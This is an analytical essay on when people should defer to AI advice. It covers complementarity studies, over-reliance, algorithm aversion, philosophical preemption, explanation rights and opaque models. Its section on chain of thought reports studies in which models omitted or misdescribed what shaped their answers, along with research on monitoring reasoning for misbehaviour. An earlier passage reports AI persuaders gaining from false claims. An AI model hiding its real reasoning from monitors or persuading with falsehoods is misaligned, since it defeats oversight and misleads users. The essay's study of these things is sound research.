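In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could choose between human and AI answers to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI had lied or was about to do something unsafe. Groups of three people, voting, were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and an AI model was right 65.3 per cent. The people were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7 per cent of the questions, so a perfect chooser would have scored 78.0 per cent. They tested many rules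 for choosing, most of which relied on how confident each side was. On average, even the best rule in each set-up scored 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources.

They did find that people add something a second AI can't easily replace, because the errors of people and models overlapped less than those of two models from different companies. Someone who could always pick the better of two answers would therefore gain more from pairing a person with a model than from pairing two models. On Wu and colleagues' medical cases, though, teams of AI models from different companies actually did better when a strong model reviewed the others' work. A partner that adds less can be more useful if the pair is better at settling disagreements.

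### Over-reliance

People rely too much on a machine when they accept advice they should have rejected. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among the most experienced radiologists, but it still dropped from 82 to 46 per cent.

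Evidence that seems to support the machine can make this worse. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had started with the right answer, doctors who saw no support in CORA's citations kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who saw support kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the questions with misleading citations may have been harder. But when CORA was right, doctors corrected their own mistakes 76.9 per cent of the time if they saw support in the citations and 34.0 per cent of the time if they didn't, so removing the citations would not clearly be an improvement.

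Help from AI can also make people's mistakes more like the machine's. Shi and colleagues' volunteers corrected 36.7 per cent of one model's errors when they worked alone, but only 20.6 per cent when the model showed them three possible answers with reasons. They got more right where the model was right, so their overall accuracy fell only from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. These people had become much less useful as a check on the AI, which is not visible in the overall figures.

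Doctors who use AI routinely may also lose skill. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who performed colonoscopies without AI before and after it became a routine part of their work. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study had no control group, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. If AI was the cause, a hospital that compares doctors using AI with the same doctors working alone will overstate the benefit, because the doctors have become worse at working alone.

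### Algorithm aversion

People can also rely on a machine too little. In experiments from 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict how well business students had done from the information in their applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's predictions and how far off they were. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's predictions or on their own. Those who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion, and concluded that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

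The three researchers found a partial remedy in 2018. People were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. Aversion to algorithms is far from universal. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people followed the same numerical advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate because of it.

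The same person can both reject correct AI advice and accept wrong advice. When the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study had been wrong and CORA was right, they accepted its advice in only 64.3 per cent of cases. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they resisted its advice in only 64.6 per cent. Telling them to trust AI more would have raised the first figure and probably lowered the second.

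Some reluctance to use AI has little to do with its accuracy. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people three AI advisers' answers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children, and then asked which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks. Participants chose no adviser 12 per cent of the time when the AI would only be consulted, and 38 per cent of the time when it would act on their behalf.

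These refusals don't count as algorithm aversion, because the dilemmas have no agreed answer that the AI was more likely to get right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers can judge whether someone relied on AI appropriately only when the problem is well defined. In their example, a hiker asks an AI which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The AI recommends the shorter path and is right about the distance, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground. Researchers who scored only the AI's answer about distance would record that the hiker was right to follow it.

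## Should a more accurate reasoner's judgment replace one's own?

The doctors who used the AI system CORA to diagnose skin diseases would have been right more often if they had copied its answers every time. Instead they weighed its advice against their own opinions, as most people would. Some philosophers, however, think we should believe what a better reasoner tells us and set our own reasons aside.

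### Preemption

Philosophers call this view preemption, and it began as a theory of government. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an order from a legitimate authority takes the place of people's own reasons about what to do, and Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in a 2012 book. Her central claim, as Jäger (2022) explains in *Epistemic Authority*, is that an authority's belief gives us a reason that replaces our other reasons on the matter rather than adding to them. Suppose a woman blames her rash on a new soap, and her dermatologist says it is ringworm. On Zagzebski's view, she needn't forget about the soap, but it shouldn't make her any less sure that she has ringworm.

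The main argument for preemption is about track records. If the dermatologist is right more often than the patient, a patient who always believes her will be right as often as she is, while one who sometimes goes back to their own opinion will usually do worse.

Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, finds further support in how we criticise people. If we tell a man to take his doctor's word for something, we can't blame him for failing to weigh all the evidence himself. Similarly, parents who fill the house with hidden cameras don't trust the babysitter. Keren also points out that a government can give people a reason to drive on the left by ordering them to, but an expert can only pass on reasons she already has. If she has no reasons for her opinion, people who rely on it have none either.

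### What it costs to adjust the answer

Suppose an adviser is right about 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions and a user is right about 70 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 questions they will disagree about 34, and the adviser will be right about 27 of those. If the user overrides a fraction k of the disagreements without any special information, her expected score is

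90 − 20 × k

Overriding the adviser half the time leaves her with 80, and overriding every time takes her back to 70. A user keeps the adviser's 90 only by never overriding.

But she can give her own opinion some weight without overriding the adviser. If she combines their track records by the rules of probability, she always ends up with the adviser's answer, and her own opinion affects only how sure she is.

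| | Questions | Adviser right | Confidence if she goes only by the adviser's record | Confidence if she also weighs her own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 66 | 63 | 90% | 95% |
| They disagree | 34 | 27 | 90% | 79% |

Both methods give 90 right answers, but weighing gives a slightly better Brier score, 0.084 instead of 0.090. The difference can affect a decision. After a disagreement, a patient who wants to be at least 85 per cent sure before having an operation would get another opinion if she used the last column, but not if she used the column before it.

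Jäger reports a similar argument by the philosopher Katherine Dormandy, who holds that adding a good reason of our own to an authority's opinion gives a belief more support. Defenders of preemption reply that this counts the same evidence twice, since the authority has probably considered our reasons already. Jäger doubts that anyone can spell this reply out, but a numerical example may do so. Suppose the user knows nothing that the adviser doesn't, so she gets the adviser's 10 wrong answers wrong too, along with 20 others. They agree on 80 questions and are both wrong about 10 of them, so when they agree, she should be only 87.5 per cent sure that they are right. If she took their agreement as extra support and said 95 per cent, she would be overconfident.

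A user can be justified in overriding the adviser when she has special information. Suppose that in 5 of the 100 cases she knows a decisive fact that the adviser lacks, and that she gets all five right while the adviser gets only one. On the other 95, the adviser gets 89 right and she gets 65. If she overrides only in the five special cases, she scores 94. But she may also think she has special information when she doesn't. Each such mistake lowers her score by about a quarter of a point on average, so if she made 16 of them, just over three for every real exception, she would do worse than someone who always copied the adviser.

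Estimates of amounts leave more room for compromise. Suppose an estate agent's valuations of a house are typically off by £10,000 and the owner's by £30,000, in either direction and for unrelated reasons. The best compromise is a weighted average that gives the owner's figure one-tenth of the weight, which reduces the typical error from the agent's £10,000 to about £9,500. Splitting the difference would raise it to about £15,800. So a small adjustment can improve on the better reasoner's answer, but people who adjust by instinct can easily go too far.

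### What the authority may have missed

Jäger illustrates the problem of missing information with a story told by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who once trained as a pilot. He had to plan a long flight and, after careful calculations, chose a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the journey by heart, called this nonsense and told him to take a different route at 5,500 feet. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his plane and left. He followed without knowing whether the instructor had considered Bocheński's reasons for the original route.

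Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend preemption, discuss a case in which a layperson clearly knows better than an expert. An astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but the layperson looks up at a clear sky and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann accept that she should take her own observation into account, but say that the question no longer falls within the astronomer's expertise, because looking is at least as good a method as his. Jäger replies that, by this reasoning, the astronomer would also lose his authority if she saw the comet exactly where he said it would be.

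Preemption can also keep people from discovering that they have chosen the wrong authority. Jennifer Lackey argues that someone brought up among extremists will sincerely judge their leaders to be the best guides to the truth, and that if he follows preemption, he will set aside the reasons that might have made him doubt them. Jäger answers that such leaders aren't authorities, because they don't know more than the follower does, but admits that this doesn't help the follower in practice.

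Lackey (2016), in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, concludes that we should neither always replace our own reasons with an authority's opinion (preemption) nor always add that opinion to them. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower kind of preemption that lets people disagree with authorities in a limited range of cases. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many exceptions to allow.

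### Lange's case for weighing AI advice

Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that the objections to preemption are even stronger when the authority is an AI system. A system with an impressive record can seem infallible, so users may assume it has accounted for facts it never had. People can often recognise a bad human adviser by her hesitation or inconsistency, but Lange thinks AI systems lack such clear signs of failure. And a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict no longer has any medical reasons for her diagnosis. This last worry applies more to programs that label X-rays than to today's chatbots, which explain their answers at length, though their explanations may not match how they reached those answers.

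Lange therefore defends a total evidence view, in which the AI's output joins the user's own reasons instead of replacing them. He turns this into a rule. A user should defer to an AI system that has proved itself in a subject unless

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making errors;
- a person or another AI system of similar reliability disagrees; or
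- the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

In practice this is closer to preemption than its name suggests, because the user defers by default. Preemptionists also allow exceptions. In one of Zagzebski's examples, a patient should stop treating her doctor as an authority if he tells her to take 4,000 pills a day.

The two views differ even less when the AI is much better than the user. If it is right 99 per cent of the time and she is right 60 per cent, with independent errors, she should be 99.3 per cent sure of its answer when they agree and 98.5 per cent sure when they don't. Few decisions depend on a difference that small. That leaves Lange's fourth exception, because even a poor reasoner may know something the AI doesn't, such as that the patient stopped taking the tablets last week.

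Lange suggests that the user can often deal with this by giving the AI the new information and asking again. Bocheński couldn't do that once his instructor had taken off. Asking again works less well with chatbots that tell users what they want to hear, which Bell (2026) lists among the problems with relying on them in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. If a user mentions the tablets but not her own theory, the chatbot is probably less likely to repeat that theory to her.

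Lange also hopes that weighing the AI's output will keep experts from losing their skills, as may have happened to the doctors who became worse at performing colonoscopies without AI's help. But a doctor who defers by default won't get much practice. She could get more by writing down her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, even if she then adopted the AI's answer every time.

### Authority or instrument?

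All this treats AI systems as a kind of expert, which some philosophers reject. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, criticises the argument that laypeople should trust AI systems because they already trust human experts whose reasoning they can't follow. She disputes that both are "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. In the summary of her talk *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also objects to how readily people say that these systems make decisions or issue diagnoses.

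Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They add that "scientific instrument" and "expert" may not be mutually exclusive categories for AI. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, had already found that AI has features of both. Zagzebski's theory leaves room for AI to be an authority because, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, she lets an object, or even a strategy, count as one.

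Another objection comes from virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual qualities of the person who has it. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that an expert must understand her subject and show intellectual abilities, and that AI systems do neither. They would grant expertise and authority to a person and an AI system working together, if the person has made the system properly her own. The claim about abilities is harder to defend now that AI systems have proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Their alternative is also open to objection, because doctors working with AI have often been less accurate than the AI alone. A patient who wants the right diagnosis might have more reason to believe the system than a doctor working with it.

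Kerasidou and Kerasidou object that medical AI finds statistical patterns, while doctors also look for causes, so AI should remain one of the doctor's tools. The distinction matters when choosing a treatment. A hospital's records might show that patients who see the chaplain are more likely to die soon afterwards. A program could use this pattern to make good predictions, but keeping the chaplain away would not prevent any deaths. The distinction matters less when deciding whether a lump is cancer. And if a randomised trial shows that patients do better when doctors follow a system's advice, the trial is evidence that following the advice causes the improvement, even if the system itself finds only statistical patterns.

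Whether an AI system is called an expert or an instrument matters less than the dispute suggests. Parents trust a thermometer over the feel of a child's forehead, though nobody thinks the thermometer is an expert. How far to believe a source depends on how often it is right about such cases and on what else one knows. The label does affect other things, such as whom to blame when the system is wrong. As a practical compromise, Bell suggests reasoning about AI systems as if they were human witnesses, without claiming that they have beliefs or intentions.

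### The novice and two experts

To defer to the better reasoner, one first has to find it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other, when she can't judge the subject herself. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments the experts give, and how well each answers the other;
- whether other experts agree;
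- their qualifications, and what people who assess experts think of them;
- any interests or biases that might distort their views; and
- their past record.

A novice can sometimes judge an expert's track record without understanding the subject because, as Goldman pointed out, a claim she can't assess now may be easy to check later. She can't follow the calculations that predict an eclipse, but she can look up on the day and see whether it happens. Agreement among experts counts as evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently, so a thousand followers who repeat whatever their teacher says add no support to his opinion.

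Grundmann adds that laypeople can look for mistakes in logic and for claims that imply something false in another field. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, is more pessimistic and argues that the public isn't equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

Bell notes that people now face the same problem with competing AI systems. They can test both systems on the same questions and compare the results with known answers, which few doctors would agree to. But a short test can mislead. Suppose one system is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, and a novice asks each of them 20 questions. The better system will score higher about 75 per cent of the time, tie 12 per cent of the time and score lower 13 per cent of the time. Published tests with many more questions are a better guide if the questions resemble the novice's and the systems' makers didn't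 run the tests.

### Why persuasiveness is a poor sign

Most people don't run tests, so they are likely to go by the first item on Goldman's list and believe whoever argues better. Goldman thought a novice could sometimes learn from this, because an expert who answers every objection quickly and smoothly may well know more. But he warned that she may just be a better debater.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reason to take that warning seriously. In four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with AI systems or with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and four world debating champions. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The elite debaters moved opinion 8.3 points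 more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had spent about eight hours on paid research and had chosen the proposals themselves.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they gave. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against an AI. Across the 13 groups compared, the average number of factual claims per conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75 per cent, so false claims seem to have helped as well.

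Listeners could hardly tell false claims from true ones. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated only 0.05 with the feeling that the other side had lied or made things up, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A novice who believes whichever source impresses her more will therefore tend to pick the one that makes more claims.

Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate, so a system's persuasiveness doesn't mean it is usually wrong. The effect on opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. But someone deciding today whether to believe an AI's medical advice will decide while the effect is still strong.

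### Deferring on moral questions

Few people object to someone who believes a mushroom is poisonous because an expert told her so. Many feel differently about Eleanor, a character in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) by the philosopher Alison Hills. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat. When she realises that it raises moral questions, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes this without thinking further.

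Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out the answer in similar cases. If she gives up meat only because her friend said so, she does the right thing without responding to what makes it right, such as the suffering of animals. Understanding matters less with mushrooms, because most of us want only to avoid being poisoned.

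Other philosophers defend moral deference. Paulina Sliwa argued in 2012 that people often have good reason to ask for moral advice, for instance when they suspect that self-interest is distorting their judgment. A man deciding how to divide an inheritance with his sister may be wise to trust a fair-minded friend over himself. David Enoch argued in 2014 that if deferring makes us less likely to wrong somebody, refusing to defer puts other people at risk for the sake of our own understanding. This seems right when the harm is serious and the decision can't wait. Hills's concern still gives Eleanor a good reason to ask her friend for an explanation and to keep thinking about it afterwards.

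Both defences assume that we can tell who is more reliable about morality. Moral questions differ most from eclipses in this respect, because no later event shows that one adviser was right about eating meat. Novices can check, for example, whether an adviser gets the facts right, treats similar cases alike and has nothing to gain from the answer, but an adviser could pass all these tests and still start from bad values. There is no accepted measure of moral accuracy like those that justify deferring to a more accurate system on X-rays.

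People have rated AI moral advice highly in studies. In 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults moral judgments written by GPT-4 and by university students, without identifying the source. The participants rated GPT-4's judgments better in almost every respect, including trustworthiness and virtue. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that people rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that in *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

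Those ratings measure how good the advice seems, and people who can't spot false facts may not spot bad moral arguments either. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl showed people advice from ChatGPT, then asked them whether it would be right to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT had argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and people's judgments tended to follow the advice they saw, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

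## Must a decision process be understood before it is trusted?

Many of the people who denied that ChatGPT's advice had changed their moral judgment must have been wrong about how they reached their own opinions. Yet people often say they could never trust an AI system with a serious decision unless they could see how it worked.

A decision process is opaque when its users cannot follow how it works. Some programs are opaque because they are too complicated. A radiologist could read all the millions of numbers inside an image-recognition network and still not know why it marked a shadow as cancer. Others are opaque because their owners keep them secret, as with COMPAS, which American courts consult about defendants.

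### Medicine that works before anyone knows why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should be willing to use opaque systems that have proved accurate, because much of medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain.

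London adds that treatments based on plausible explanations have done great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, a drastic operation for breast cancer, because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements had higher rates of lung cancer and death. London therefore thinks testing matters more than theory, and he calls it "a lethal prejudice" to generally prefer simpler but less accurate models.

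Critics often cite a program, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home could have killed some of these patients.

London replies that the program correctly predicted who dies under normal care, and that it would be a mistake to use it to answer a different question. He would approve each system only for the task it has been tested on, and only after trials comparing it with ordinary care. This is a good rule, but the program's record of correct predictions would not have revealed the problem, while anyone who saw how asthma affected its predictions could have spotted the danger before a trial began. A record can justify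 trust in a decision only if it covers the decision itself, not just a prediction used to make it.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, defend the use of opaque processes more generally. They write about computer simulations, such as climate models, which go through more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. If scientists had to check every step, they could never be justified in believing the results. Durán and Formanek instead adapt Goldman's process reliabilism. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence that it does:

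- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. If they all predict that an epidemic will peak in March, the prediction is less likely to come from a quirk of one model.
- **History.** Similar simulations have succeeded or failed in the past.
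- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, because one expert's opinion may be idiosyncratic.

Goldman's theory requires a method to be reliable, but it doesn't require people to show that it is. Durán and Formanek do require reasons for trusting the tests, though they admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. Their view therefore requires a good deal of understanding, though not of every step. Somebody has to know what the equations are and why the measurements are a fair test.

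Durán has since extended the account to algorithms in general, but not all of the evidence carries over easily. Engineers can check a climate model against equations from physics. A program that learned to predict reoffending from court records has no such theory behind it, so its users depend much more on its track record, which is a good guide only to the extent that future cases resemble past ones.

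The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a different worry, about very serious errors that are too rare to affect the statistics. Suppose a face-recognition program nearly always identifies the right suspect but once picks out an innocent man. Reliabilists can fairly answer that one mistake in many thousands doesn't make a method unreliable. But the man needs a way to show that his case is the mistake, and the program's excellent record will count against him.

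### What explanations are for

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a statistical model to help decide which schoolteachers to fire. The model was complex and its details were secret, and teachers couldn't find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, who taught mathematics, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions they can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and many employers. She bases this right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them and getting mistakes corrected.

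A good overall record does not show that a particular decision is right. For example, a bank's program might be right about 95 per cent of loan applicants but wrong to turn down a woman who wants to open a café.

- **Finding errors.** The record tells the bank that about one decision in 20 is wrong. It doesn't say which ones, or whether someone typed her income incorrectly.
- **Contesting the decision.** To appeal, she needs to know what counted against her and why the bank thinks it relevant.
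- **Planning.** If she wants to apply again next year, she needs to know whether to pay off her credit card or save a larger deposit.

A better record would make a wrong refusal less likely, but it would never tell her any of these things.

The explanation needn't describe every step. Vredenburgh describes an Australian program that looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits. It averaged each person's yearly income over the fortnights. Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when he claims benefits. The program would treat him as earning $1,000 every fortnight, and could demand money back for months in which he had no income. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see what had gone wrong and correct their debts without knowing more about how the program had handled their case.

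Raw evidence is often less useful. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, realised that the tests might discriminate against people with bipolar disorder and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, so Vredenburgh would give people free access to experts as well as explanations. She thinks the costs would be tolerable, since institutions would only have to explain their main rules and the reasons for them.

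*No right to an explanation* argues that, in most cases, people have no right to most kinds of explanation. Vredenburgh, who defends such a right, allows exceptions. She would forbid opaque procedures that impose serious harms, or decide what people are entitled to, if those affected have no chance to learn how to follow the rules. She would accept vaguer explanations when an institution is handing out benefits.

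Her argument applies less well to diagnosis. Patients can't avoid a tumour by learning the rules of the program that detects it, so they gain more from accuracy than from knowing those rules. They may still want to know why their doctor recommends one treatment over another, because they have to live with the side effects. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a convincing case against opaque systems that act alone, but not against every medical AI that can't be explained.

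### Does an understandable model have to be less accurate?

London's argument assumes that understanding costs accuracy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, denies that it generally does. When the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or income, she says, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. Her best example is a program that learned three rules from court data in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if

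- he is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences; or
- the person has more than three previous offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information.

Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being entered wrongly, a form with 130 answers has about a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3 per cent for a form with three answers. An error in one of three answers is more likely to change the result, but it is also much easier to notice. After Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was refused parole, he discovered that someone had answered a question about him wrongly on his COMPAS form. He couldn't show how much the error mattered,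 because the company that made COMPAS kept the weights secret.

Understanding a model can also improve it. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, switching methods on the same data changed accuracy by at most 1 per cent. The team gained far more by looking at what a model had learned and correcting the problems they noticed in the data. Researchers also found that a network analysing X-rays was responding to the word "portable" on the images, which described the machine, not the patient.

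Rudin is much more critical of programs that explain other programs. These usually work by finding a simpler model that gives mostly the same answers but may reach them differently. For example, a program might predict arrests from age and criminal record alone. Because both are correlated with race in American data, a second program could imitate its predictions fairly well using race, and then "explain" that a defendant is high-risk because he is black. A judge who believed this would be wrong about what the first program did. Rudin adds that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can't trust the original program either. That goes too far, since a wrong explanation doesn't make an accurate program less accurate. But a wrong explanation is useless to a defendant who is trying to find out what went wrong.

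Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an understandable one performs equally well. London could accept most of this, since it sacrifices no accuracy. They still disagree about the benefits of understanding a model, because London worries that people who can read one will mistake its correlations for causes. Rudin's proposal also applies less to systems with no simple equivalent. Three rules can predict arrests about as well as COMPAS, but a short list of rules cannot replace an AI system that writes software or discusses a patient's symptoms.

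### How well do people know their own reasons?

Some people demand explanations from machines because they think human experts can provide them. A doctor can say why she suspects appendicitis, and a judge can write an opinion. This comparison assumes that the reasons people give are the ones that led to their decisions.

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a series of experiments that cast doubt on people's ability to explain their own choices. In one, they asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

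In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered apparently unrelated questions. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the share of expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

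People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Students who read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* said that a description of a baby's messy crib had made it more moving, but students who read it without that description found it just as moving. When the second group guessed what effect the description would have had, their guesses closely matched the first group's reports. The first group may therefore have been relying on the same common-sense theory as everyone else, rather than on special insight into their own minds.

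These results don't show that people know nothing about their reasons, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings experiment concerns the causes of a decision process, and that people can be aware of the process without knowing its causes. In the five studies in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people choose between options such as homes to rent and then say how they had chosen. They compared these reports with the method that each person's choices revealed, and their work challenges the view that people have little insight into such decisions.

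Even so, a sincere human explanation can leave out something that mattered, and this affects some uses of explanations more than others. If a judge justifies her decision by writing that the evidence was insufficient, an appeal court can examine the evidence and decide whether she was right, even if the defendant's accent influenced her. But the court can't tell from her opinion whether she was prejudiced, because a prejudiced judge could write the same one. To find the prejudice, someone would have to compare many cases that differ in accent but little else, as Nisbett and Wilson did with stockings.

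### What AI models write about their reasoning

Many AI models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This could make their decisions easier to understand if the written reasoning is accurate. Researchers have tested its accuracy in much the same way as Nisbett and Wilson tested people's explanations of their own behaviour.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint added, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. The experiment shows that a detailed and sensible chain of thought can omit what changed the answer, though both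 models are now far behind the best.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Like the judge's opinion, this explanation justified the answer but misdescribed how the model had reached it. But models do have some information about themselves. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to questions, and each predicted its own better than other models could.

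A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach an answer. The evaluation group METR adapted the hint experiment in 2025, using hints so complicated that models had to work them out in writing. The models nearly always showed that they were using the hints. *The AI Black Box*, from Massachusetts General Hospital, applies this distinction to medicine. An AI that needs to write out its steps to solve a difficult case can't easily hide them. One that recognises an obvious abnormality on an X-ray may add an explanation it doesn't need, and a later version could drop it.

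In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend reading models' reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave, but only alongside other safety methods. They warn that developers could easily lose this opportunity depending on how they build future models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the visible reasoning of leading models is becoming less informative.

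### Answers that can be checked

Sometimes nobody needs to understand the process, because people can check the result. A customer doesn't need to know how a locksmith made a key if it opens the door.

Mathematical proof is the best example. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are

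determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

Written out in full, the determinant and the permanent of a grid with 13 rows and 13 columns each have more than six billion terms. Mathematicians have long known shortcuts for the determinant, but nobody had found one for the permanent. The proofs show that none exists, in the sense that the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

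Both companies also published their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that Anthropic's version has about 73,000 lines, and according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, it passed three independently written checking programs. People can accept the proof without knowing how Claude found it, how often Claude is right about mathematics or whether its chain of thought reflects its actual reasoning. If Claude had made a logical mistake, the checkers would have rejected the proof. A second copy of Claude might have repeated the mistake, but the checkers work completely differently.

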